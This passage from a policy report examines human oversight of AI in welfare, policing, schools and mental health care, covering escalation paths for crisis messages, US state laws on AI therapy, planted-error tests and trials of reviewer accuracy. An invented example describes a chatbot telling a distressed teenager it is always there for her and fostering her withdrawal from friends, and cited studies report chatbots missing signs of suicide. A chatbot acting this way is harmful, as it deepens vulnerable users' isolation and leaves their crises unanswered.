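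Reviewers also need to know the work. At the NDIS briefing, staff heard that a health background would be "highly desirable but not mandatory" for the new assessors. The centre that accredits people to use I-CAN normally requires a clinical or similar qualification. An assessor without such a qualification can follow the interview guide, but may not realise that Tom's seizures mean he needs help all night.

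Relying on a system may also weaken the skills people need to oversee it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that an organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks that person to check that it is working properly. A caseworker who mostly approves outputs gets little practice at deciding claims, yet she is expected to take over when a claim is too unusual for the system. The EDPS partly attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 to pilots who relied on automated systems they did not understand well, and who could not fly the plane manually when those systems failed. This example concerns inadequate training as much as lost skill, and it offers little evidence of how quickly a teacher's or psychiatrist's judgment might decline.

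The experiments with clinicians described earlier can't settle that question either, because they measured the effect of advice on a limited number of prepared cases. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test how people perform without the system, both before they start using it and months later, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. Otherwise, a change in staff or harder cases could explain a decline.

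A deployer can take precautions against loss of skill without waiting for such a study. If a reviewer decides two of her 24 daily cases without seeing the system's output, she decides about 40 a month on her own. A colleague can check some of these for signs that her skills are declining. New staff need more of this practice, because they may never have learned to do the job without the system.

### Targets and managers

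A reviewer may have power, knowledge and a clear head but still approve outputs she doubts because her employer rewards speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The EDPS describes this as a failure of fitting intentions, though the managers who set the targets contributed more to it than the staff did.

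An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also cites, suggests that this pressure need not be explicit. In it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from one that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied. Teachers and psychiatrists might resist this pressure better, since their professions expect them to put the pupil or patient first, but the experiment did not test this.

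A deployer should therefore check what its targets reward. The DWP's headline measure for its claim reviews is savings. If managers judged individual reviewers only by that measure, a reviewer would gain nothing by finding that a claimant had been underpaid. She would have more reason to look for underpayments if managers gave her equal credit for correcting underpayments and overpayments, and a colleague checked some of her decisions for accuracy.

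Managers who chose the system have a reason to discourage overrides, because each one suggests that they chose badly. Sterz and colleagues describe a related conflict, when the same person must recruit the best candidates and oversee the fairness of the hiring software. Reviewers should be able to report faults to someone who had no part in the purchase, such as a member of the governing body. The EDPS also summarises Johann Laux's proposals to rotate people through oversight roles and have several people share decisions. These proposals draw on political theory about how institutions can guard against self-interest, so they rest more on argument than on tests with reviewers.

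A small school may have no independent reviewer, because the head who chose the software probably also manages the person who checks it. In a trust like Nadia's, two schools could exchange twenty cases a term, so that someone who works for a different head reviews each coordinator's decisions.

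## Overseeing chatbots that talk directly to patients and pupils

A caseworker or teacher can usually review an AI system's output before it affects anyone, but a patient reads a chatbot's reply as soon as the software produces it. Suppose a clinic offers a chatbot to 500 people on its waiting list, and each receives 20 replies a day. At 30 seconds a reply, approving one day's replies would take about 83 hours. That is about six hours each for fourteen clinicians, who would help the patients far more by spending that time treating them.

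Approving replies one at a time would also miss some of the harm. Maya, an invented 16-year-old on the list, tells the chatbot that her friends are tired of her. It answers kindly and says it is always there for her. Its replies stay just as kind all week, and by Friday she has stopped answering her friends' messages. A reviewer who saw any one of those replies would probably have approved it.

### Limits, samples and the power to stop

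The clinic can still oversee the chatbot at other points. Its governing body can limit in advance what the chatbot does and who may use it. Software can alert a clinician during a conversation, staff can read a sample of conversations afterwards, and a named person can withdraw the service. The clinician who receives alerts is on the loop, and the governing body is over the loop. Nobody is in the loop for an ordinary reply.

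Daniel Barron, a Harvard physician and contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), says limits should depend on the task. He would let AI book appointments or give standard sleep advice with little supervision, but would want significant human oversight of a diagnosis. Such limits are harder to enforce than to write because a patient can raise any subject, so the clinic also has to decide what the chatbot does when Maya asks about her medication.

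The contributors disagree about who should have access to these chatbots. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, would restrict use by people with psychotic disorders and people at risk of suicide, and would restrict or carefully control it for young and elderly people. Holly DuBois, a psychiatrist who ran care delivery at the digital health company Mindstrong, replies that someone with bipolar disorder doesn't have permanently impaired judgment, and that people with severe illnesses are often the ones who can't get other care. A clinic could partly reconcile these views by assessing each patient and reassessing them when their condition changes.

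Staff can find common faults by reading a random sample of conversations, but they are likely to miss rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous reply, a sample of 300 has only about a 26 per cent chance of including one. Staff should also read the conversations that the software flags, and follow some users' conversations over several weeks to notice a pattern like Maya's.

Withdrawing a chatbot can harm its users. The Academy's report cites a study of adolescents in which the share showing signs of relying on AI companions rose from 17 per cent at the start to 24 per cent later. It also notes that there were no studies of what happens when people stop using such tools. A clinic that may have to switch off its chatbot suddenly needs a plan for telling its users and offering them something else.

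### Must a human always be in the loop?

The Academy put this question to six contributors and chose not to seek a consensus. Kleinman answered that a human must always be in the loop, and that AI should add to clinical judgment but never operate independently of it. He knew of no evaluation of real outcomes showing that AI was safe and effective in mental health care.

Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, also wants a human in the loop for now, but he would match the amount of oversight to the evidence and sees fully autonomous therapy as a possible future goal. He writes that Therabot's trial had strong results, but that staff monitored the conversations. A clinic that uses the chatbot without monitoring therefore can't assume it will get the same results. Models have improved since he wrote, but greater capability alone doesn't meet his conditions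 for independent use, which are extensive testing and regulatory approval.

Hank Greely, who studies the law and ethics of biomedical technology, thinks it is foolish to say "always" about a field that changes so quickly. He puts the burden of proof on those who promote AI. If they can show that care without a human in the loop is at least as good, he would not require one, but he would still want people to decide whether and how to use the system. Barron's answer again depends on the task.

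The psychologist Robert Levenson expects some chatbots to miss suicidal or violent behaviour, and asks how often human therapists miss it too. He also suggests clients may one day want an AI to check their therapist. Alison Darcy, founder of the chatbot company Woebot Health, mostly discusses regulation, and asks that chatbots at least have clear protocols for self-harm and other dangers.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "in the loop" means. The Academy's background text describes a licensed clinician who prescribes the chatbot, monitors its effects and deals with any harm. That clinician wouldn't approve each reply, so she is "on the loop" by the definitions used here. Jacobson could accept this arrangement today, and perhaps Kleinman could too if the clinician kept control of the treatment. They differ more clearly about the future, because good trial results would change Jacobson's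 and Greely's answers but might not change Kleinman's.

### Could the requirement leave people with no care?

Nearly half of Americans with a mental illness receive no treatment, and those who do wait 48 days on average, according to the Academy's report. More than half of US counties have no psychiatrist. If every chatbot needs a clinician to oversee it, some of these people may get no help from either. DuBois accepts that a trained human is critical but thinks the human can step in less often than people assume, and she warns that limiting access could hold back badly needed progress. Kacie Kelly, of the Meadows Mental Health Policy Institute, sees a role for AI tools in helping people who are waiting for a clinician or who might otherwise get no care.

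Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the choice between a chatbot and nothing. She argues that the money going into AI therapy could train an "army" of mental health professionals, and that the shortage of them looks inevitable only because people assume they must spend the money on technology. Kleinman fears that health companies will replace people with chatbots because chatbots are cheaper. According to a review cited in the report, there is a risk of a two-tier system in which disadvantaged people get only AI while better-off people keep their therapists.

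Turkle's argument is stronger against a government than against Maya's clinic, which can't redirect a technology company's investment and has 500 people waiting. But the clinic can stop the chatbot from hiding the shortage. It can keep chatbot users on the waiting list, count them as untreated, and refuse to use the chatbot as a reason to leave a post vacant.

The case for access also depends on how ill the patients are. Chatbots have generally done better than waiting lists in trials, but most of this research covers short-term relief of mild or moderate symptoms, and much of it predates large language models. It supports offering Maya a chatbot while she waits if her symptoms are mild, but it gives little reason to leave someone with severe depression alone with one, even where no clinician is available.

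Requiring a clinician to approve every reply would end the service. Requiring one only to answer alerts and read samples would still make it more expensive, and some clinics might be unable to afford it. Those clinics could offer a narrower tool that needs less supervision, such as one that gives sleep advice and a crisis number.

### An escalation path, step by step

The clinic needs to decide well in advance what will happen if Maya tells its chatbot at eleven one night that everyone would be better off without her.

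A chatbot first has to recognise that a message may be a sign of suicidal thinking. Kleinman writes that no evidence yet suggests AI can effectively identify crises. Barron cites research by Mansoor and Ansari as showing that AI can detect signs of crisis, though they too want detection tied to services run by people. The evidence on chatbots in ordinary use is discouraging. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites one study in which companion chatbots failed to recognise or properly address signs of crisis in many conversations. In another study it cites, general chatbots used as therapists frequently missed suicidal thoughts. The Academy gives no rates for either study.

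Developers have often not looked for harm. A systematic review cited by the Academy found only two trials that explicitly monitored adverse events, though newer studies do better. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of chatbots that support cancer patients, found 15 of 24 reports that described some human or expert oversight, but only eight that described a referral or other response to a crisis. Some projects may have had a crisis procedure and not reported it, but a deployer can't assume that "expert oversight" means someone will respond when a patient is in danger.

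A company's own figures can be hard to interpret, as Woebot's detector shows. Staff reviewed conversations to measure what share of its alerts were right and what share of worrying messages it caught, but Darcy doesn't give the results. She reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group of that size would normally have about 17 suicides a month. Even if Woebot's users were at much lower risk than average, the company probably detected no serious events because it could learn so little about them.

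False alarms also add up, because the software screens every message. If Maya's clinic receives 10,000 messages a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff get ten false alarms a day, which take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health* describes VERA-MH, a set of criteria led by the company Spring Health for testing whether a chatbot recognises a crisis and passes it to a clinician. Before buying a chatbot, the clinic should ask for results from a test like this, with missed crises and false alarms reported separately.

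**Replying to the person.** Maya will read the chatbot's next message before anyone else can reach her. Some chatbots end the conversation when a safety rule applies. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that this can cause further harm, because someone who has just confided in the chatbot may feel rejected and become more distressed. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* likewise reports that people can experience generic warnings or abrupt redirection as rejection, and supports keeping the conversation going while moving the person towards human care. Ni and Yang's paper is conceptual and doesn't show how often this harm occurs. But acknowledging what Maya wrote, giving her a crisis number and keeping the conversation open has little downside, provided that the chatbot doesn't go on to improvise therapy.

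**Deciding who is told.** The alert should go to a named role with a deputy. For Maya, this might be the duty clinician, who can read her file and phone her. Sending every alert to her parents would be simpler, but they may be part of what she fears. Sending it to the police could lead to a forced hospital visit, as some school monitoring alerts have. A person should therefore decide whether to involve anyone outside the clinic, unless Maya's life is in immediate danger and no clinician can be reached in time.

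**Responding in time.** A duty clinician who works office hours won't see Maya's message until morning. Darcy reports that when a New Jersey health provider offered Woebot to patients, more than three-quarters of their encounters with it took place outside clinic hours. A clinic can pay for cover at night, arrange for a crisis service to take its alerts, or tell users plainly that nobody is monitoring their messages. Woebot took the last approach, telling users repeatedly that it was not a crisis service and that no human would read their words in real time. It told them again when it detected worrying language. Its staff had to report serious events within 24 hours of learning of them, but this reporting deadline did not guarantee users any help.

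Telling Maya that no one monitors the chat live is much better than letting her believe that someone is reading, but it doesn't make the chatbot suitable for people who are likely to need urgent help.

Before Maya's first conversation, the clinic should tell her who may read what she writes, what would cause them to read it and whom they might contact, and then ask for her consent. She could name an adult she trusts as a contact. A consent form signed months earlier is easy to forget, so the chatbot should remind her what she agreed to.

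Human review reduces privacy, because strangers may read things Maya has told nobody else. Patients have reason to fear this. According to the Academy's report, the mental health company Cerebral improperly shared 3.1 million users' self-assessments with advertisers. If Maya expects an alert to reach her parents, she may stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, and the clinic would then receive fewer alerts and miss more crises. Parents can fairly reply that they can't protect a child from a danger they don't know about. A clinic can partly meet both concerns by having a clinician talk to Maya first and then, where it is safe, decide with her what to tell her parents.

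**Keeping a record and following up.** The record should show what Maya wrote, what the chatbot replied, who read the alert and when, and what that person decided and why. Someone should contact her again within a day or two, even if the alert turned out to be false. A clinic can also send planted test messages at night and at weekends to check whether alerts reach anyone.

### A framework for counselling records

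*A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (Yang and Ha, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan for human control of AI in counselling, but it covers a narrower task than the one Maya's chatbot performs. The software drafts summaries of counselling sessions or predicts a client's risk after a counsellor has talked to the client, and a clinician checks the output before it enters the record.

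The framework has seven stages. Staff take in the data and remove identifying details, the AI produces its output, and a safety gate screens it. The gate checks whether the source supports the summary, whether the draft leaves out self-harm, violence, abuse, trauma or addiction, whether it implies a diagnosis nobody has made, and whether it exposes private details or lacks a required section. A clinician then approves, edits or rejects the draft or asks for further assessment, and only what she approves enters the record. If she dismisses a high-risk flag, she has to record her reasons. The last two stages are monitoring after launch and governance by the institution.

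Yang and Ha also define five levels of use. Level 0 is research away from patients, and level 1 is a supervised internal pilot. Level 2, a limited pilot of decision support, requires local figures on false alarms and missed cases. Level 3 is routine supervised use with monitoring. At level 4, the AI would affect records or decisions without human confirmation. Yang and Ha do not authorise this on current evidence. Levels 1 to 3 each have a rule for stopping, so a clinic must decide in advance what would make it suspend the system.

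Researchers studied documents and models released with a Korean dataset of 1,661 counselling sessions to find out what could go wrong. They also applied automatic rules to 139 summaries written by a language model. Eight summaries (5.8 per cent) appeared to omit words about self-harm or suicide, 21 omitted words about trauma or violence, and 57 contained important clinical terms that the rules couldn't find in the source. The rules flagged 127 of the 139 summaries (91.4 per cent) at least once.

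Yang and Ha stress that these figures are not error rates, because no clinician checked whether each flag was right. Even so, if the gate flags nine summaries in ten, its flags are little help in finding the ones that most need attention, and the clinician may start to click through them. Keyword rules may also work poorly on the framework's own example, an invented client who only hints at hopelessness and at being a burden.

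Nobody has tested the framework with clinicians or clients. Yang and Ha say it does not establish safety or effectiveness, and they call for simulations, usability tests and independent expert review. The risk models it draws on have reported accuracies of 67 to 74 per cent, but the figures needed to work out how many at-risk people the models miss were not reported.

A chatbot can't use the gate as designed, because Maya can't wait for a clinician to approve a reply. It would also fall outside the authorised levels, at least in spirit, because its replies reach the client without human confirmation. But the staged launch, stopping rules, named clinical owner and recorded reasons would suit a chatbot service.

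### American laws on AI therapy

Several American states have decided that sampling and alerts are not enough. An early example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, took effect on 1 August 2025. It is meant to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Each breach carries a penalty of up to $10,000, Quartz (2026) reports. A clause in the terms of service does not count as a client's consent. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and apps sold only as self-help.

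Nevada adopted a similar ban in June 2025 and extended it to public schools. Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Colorado's law, in force since 12 August, prohibits AI from providing therapy independently but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative work (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Maine allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026).

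Vermont's law began as a bill to prohibit mental health services that use AI "in whole or in part". The less strict version enacted in June 2026 allows services that a mental health professional provides, and exempts work approved by an institutional review board, which vets research on people, or by a privacy board. The exemption matters because the evidence Greely and Jacobson ask for can come only from trials.

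Other states regulate what people are told about the service. Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose what they are, while Tennessee and Idaho forbid chatbots to claim to be qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Holland & Knight (2026) report that from January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI. Aldhalimi, a Yale researcher who compared the legal texts in four states, calls the regulation fragmented and notes that no federal framework exists.

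The bans probably restrict clinics and companies that sell therapy more than they restrict people's private use of general chatbots. If Maya lived in Illinois, her clinic could not replace her therapist with software, but she could still tell a general chatbot that everyone would be better off without her. "Millions of people are using these tools and they're not going back," the head of the chatbot company Earkick told Newsday. Her point is hard to dispute, though she has a commercial interest in making it. A ban could push people from a specialised chatbot with an escalation path to a general one with no clinician behind it, though nobody has shown this has happened.

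### What a teacher can see and change in an AI tutor

An AI tutor raises the same problem, usually with lower stakes. If 28 pupils each receive 30 replies in a lesson, their teacher would have 840 replies to check before the next class. A wrong explanation of fractions does less harm than a missed crisis, and the teacher can correct it the next day if she knows about it.

What the teacher knows depends on what the software shows her. A dashboard of scores might show that Nadia completed nine of ten questions without showing that the AI tutor gave her most of the answers. A summary written by the same AI could repeat the tutor's mistake. The full conversation would show both the help and the mistake, so the teacher should be able to open it. She could read three conversations after each lesson, choosing one at random, one from a pupil who got stuck and one from a pupil who did surprisingly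 well.

The teacher also needs to be able to act on what she finds. A well-designed tutor would let her set the topic and level, block full answers until a pupil has tried, correct an explanation for the whole class, and switch the tutor off for one child or for everyone. If only the provider can change these settings, she has to wait for a support desk to fix a problem she can already see.

Pupils can't be expected to catch the tutor's errors, since they are still learning the material. The Academy's report cites a study in which 41 per cent of teenagers struggled to tell real medical content from fabricated. That task is harder than most schoolwork, but the finding is still a reason for the teacher to check the explanations as well as the marks.

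Turkle argues that children should not use AI that pretends to be in a relationship with them, because they are still learning from other people how relationships work. A school can follow this advice by choosing an AI tutor that doesn't call itself a friend or ask children to confide in it. Some pupils will confide in it anyway. A boy who types "I can't do this any more" under a maths problem probably means the maths, but the school still needs a named adult who will see the message and ask him what he meant.

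## Testing whether the oversight works

The easiest measure of a human check is how often reviewers change the system's output. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report gender violence. Officers answer a list of questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

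Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit of the system, gives the same figure and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The figure alone doesn't show this. If VioGén rated 5 per cent of women too low and officers raised exactly those ratings, they would keep 95 per cent of the ratings and make no mistakes. If it rated 20 per cent too low, officers who kept 95 per cent would miss at least three-quarters of its errors.

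A single death can't show whether the oversight works either. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid, who went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which recounts the case, also says that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Her death shows how serious a missed case can be, but not how many such cases officers miss or catch.

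According to the audit text in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked. An officer's workload doesn't change how much danger a woman is in, so this suggests that some officers keep scores they would otherwise have questioned. The auditors warn that their sample was not representative.

A low override rate may also reflect pressure from managers, like those in Poland's employment offices who discouraged or prohibited overrides. A high rate does not show that oversight works either, since a reviewer who overrides half of all outputs at random would also have one. To judge a review, an organisation needs to know how many overrides were right and how many errors the reviewers missed.

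### When a review reduces errors

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine whether the review reduces errors: the share of the system's outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that the reviewer catches (*d*), and the share of correct outputs that she overrides (*f*).

Without a review, the error rate is *e*. The reviewer leaves *e*(1 − *d*) of the errors in place and adds (1 − *e*)*f* new ones by overriding correct outputs. The error rate after the review is therefore

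*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means the reviewer has to correct more outputs than she spoils.

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong (the figures are invented). The table shows what happens with different reviewers and with a better system.

| | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
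|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Reviewer who overrides more correct outputs | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Careful reviewer with a better system | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |

The first two reviewers catch errors equally well, but one improves the decisions and the other makes them worse. A test that measured only the errors they caught would not distinguish them.

In the last row, the careful reviewer still catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct outputs. But the better system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, so she corrects 12 errors and introduces 49, nearly tripling the total to 57. When a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of its errors reduces the total only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 1.2 per cent of its correct outputs. An office that upgrades its software should therefore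 test its review again, even if the staff and procedures haven't changed.

The formula also shows why the override rate is a poor test of oversight. The careful reviewer overrides 105 of the 1,000 outputs, 60 of them rightly. A colleague could also override 105 but be right only 40 times, which would leave 125 errors. The office can check how often overrides are right by having an experienced caseworker decide a sample of the overridden claims without seeing either the system's or the reviewer's decision. If more than half of the overrides were right, the review is reducing errors.

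This rule applies only to yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one. A psychiatrist who rejects the wrong antidepressant may still replace it with another wrong one.

The formula compares the results of review with those of the system working alone, but the office may not have worked that way before. If caseworkers without the system would have made 150 errors, even the reviewer who leaves 130 improves on the old arrangement, though she does worse than the system alone. The office should know both facts.

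### When some errors do more harm

An error count gives every error the same weight, even if wrongly stopping a family's payments does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing them.

If all 100 of the system's errors are payments it wrongly stops, they cause 500 units of harm. The reviewer who catches 60 of them but overrides 90 correct outputs leaves 40 families without money and lets 90 incorrect payments continue. Harm falls to 290 units, even though errors rise from 100 to 130.

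If all the errors are instead payments the system wrongly continues, they do 100 units of harm. The careful reviewer stops 60 of them, but she also stops 45 correct payments. Errors fall to 85, but the harm rises to 265 units.

In general, the review reduces harm if *ed* times the harm of an error she corrects is greater than (1 − *e*)*f* times the harm of an error she introduces. The governing body has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of harm, as it does when it sets a threshold. It should also ask for results for each group of claimants separately, because a review that reduces harm overall may increase it for disabled people.

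### Planted-error tests

In ordinary work, nobody knows which errors a reviewer missed. A planted-error test solves this by mixing outputs known to be wrong into the reviewer's cases. For example, staff might take 50 closed claims, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and spread them among 2,000 ordinary claims. The software must stop decisions on the planted claims from reaching claimants.

If the reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the estimate of *d* is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Halving the margin would require four times as many planted errors. If five reviewers each had ten of the cases, each reviewer's margin would be about 30 points, so the test would be a poor basis for ranking or disciplining them.

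For the result to be meaningful, each test file must contain information that reveals the planted error. Otherwise, reviewers will fail the test for missing something they could not have known. The errors should resemble real ones, such as those that claimants have exposed on appeal, because reviewers may spot an absurd recommendation and still miss a plausible one. They should also be rare, since reviewers who find an error every few minutes will probably read more carefully than usual. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when.

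The office also needs to estimate *f*. It can add outputs that two experienced caseworkers have independently confirmed to the reviewer's cases, and count how many the reviewer overrides. If the reviewer overrides four of 200, the estimate is 2 per cent, but the true figure could be from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. To estimate *e*, the office can have caseworkers decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the system's output, then compare their decisions with the system's. Where experts often disagree, as they do about psychiatric treatment, this comparison measures disagreement with the system as well as error.

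These margins matter most when the system is accurate. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, reviewers correct slightly more errors than they introduce even at the worst ends of both ranges, about 46 compared with 45 per 1,000 claims. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the best estimate is that they correct 12 errors and introduce about 20 per 1,000 claims, but the test is too small to rule out a net benefit. The office would need many more confirmed-correct cases to tell whether review helps at that error rate.

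In a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) suggests also testing whether feedback improves oversight. The office could tell half of its reviewers which errors they had missed, then compare the two halves in the next round.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something like a planted-error test. The software miscalculated some of the child-risk scores shown to call workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers overrode many of the errors. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) counts this among the studies in which experts partly made up for an algorithm's faults by using other information about the case. Because the errors were real, the workers had no reason to be unusually alert, but an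 accident like this only shows how workers respond to the errors that happen to occur.

### What experiments have found

Most experiments give less reason for confidence. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), reviewed over a hundred studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. As Grimon and Mills summarise it, the review suggests that the combination is more likely to succeed when people have more knowledge of the task than the algorithm has, and know where their advantage lies.

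The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending tested people who had no such advantage. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had got more sums right or repaid more.

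The "generic" AI used applicants' gender and nationality to grade them, and the "fair" AI did not. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, if any. The AI and the professionals had the same few facts about each applicant, such as age, education, income and an interview score.

Even when the AI preferred one applicant as strongly as its grades allowed, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The average results show that they would have done better to follow the advice. A news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that the professionals followed both systems equally often but does not give the rate, so a reader could wrongly assume that they accepted whatever the AI recommended.

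| | Loan repaid, per 100 units lent | Correct sums by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Following every fair recommendation | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Following every generic recommendation | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The professionals who decided alone did no better than chance, and the AI's advice did not improve results. The last two rows may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, attributes the results to aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

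The formula shows that indiscriminate overriding can add more errors than it removes. If a reviewer overrode 45 per cent of outputs whether they were right or wrong, she would correct 45 of the benefits office's 100 errors in 1,000 claims and introduce 405 new ones. Overriding in this way reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

The generic AI shifted the professionals' choices towards the groups it favoured. Men who decided alone tended to prefer female applicants, but men who used the generic AI preferred male ones. Its use also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not stop German professionals from favouring German applicants. Even if reviewers reject much of an AI's advice, a small influence on each choice can produce discrimination across thousands of decisions.

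A staff survey is a poor substitute for a test, because asking the professionals would not have revealed any of this. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and those who used the generic AI rated it just as fair as the others rated theirs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about experienced staff doing their normal work, because recruiters usually meet candidates and rarely have to guess how fast someone adds numbers. Some participants said the applicant details and the format of the AI's advice did not reflect their jobs well.

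### A child protection trial with real families

Grimon and Mills tested an algorithm in real decisions and measured whether children came to harm. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which families to investigate. In the trial, they could visit only about 30 per cent of them. For each report, the team heard the full allegation read aloud. One member could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 and 48 per cent at a score of 20. The team kept discussing the report until everyone agreed what to do.

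The algorithm relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use race or the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it used, but the score condensed a long record into one number. Workers could choose whether to use the score, and training before the trial taught them not to decide on it alone. Their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

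A computer randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or withheld, and households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Grimon and Mills compared the two groups using the children's hospital records from across the state, starting 30 days after the report. They chose hospital visits because many cases of abuse never reach the authorities, and because social workers' decisions could not directly affect hospital records.

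Children whose scores the teams could see had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a reduction of about 0.03 per child from the control group's average of 0.17. The estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. All six components fell, but none of the falls was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components in advance but not the method of combining them, though several other methods gave similar results.

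The teams using the tool seem to have chosen better which families to visit. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores, but investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the cases they visited, compared with 6 per cent without the tool. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards than similar children in the control group (a marginally significant result), which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

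One possible explanation is that the score summarised the family's history, which may have left workers more time to think about what had changed. In their discussion notes, teams with the tool wrote more often about who else was in the household and how the present situation differed from the past. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

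The results on inequality are less certain than the paper's abstract implies. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding that their software had calculated it incorrectly.

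There is better evidence that the tool changed whom the teams investigated. Without it, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, some groups in this comparison had only a few dozen children, and the estimate of the overall fall in investigations of Black children was imprecise.

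### How the algorithm would have done alone

The randomized trial compared social workers' decisions with and without an algorithm. It therefore tested whether the algorithm improved their decisions. Testing whether social workers improved on the algorithm's decisions would have required a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. State law ruled this out because it requires investigating some allegations regardless of the family's history and forbids investigating allegations that do not amount to abuse or neglect.

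Grimon and Mills estimated the missing comparison instead. They assumed that the algorithm would select the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation. If workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would not have selected, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. They then tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

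With realistic values, workers using the tool did better than this generous estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger values, the two did about equally well. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families. This estimate needs fewer assumptions. The results give some support to keeping people in charge but do not prove that people outperformed the algorithm.

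A county might also consider requiring an investigation of every child with a very high score. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, where teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above average where they could. Teams that saw the score had apparently already found many of the children such a rule was meant to protect, so the rule would have added investigations with little further benefit.

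### Why the combination may have worked in Colorado

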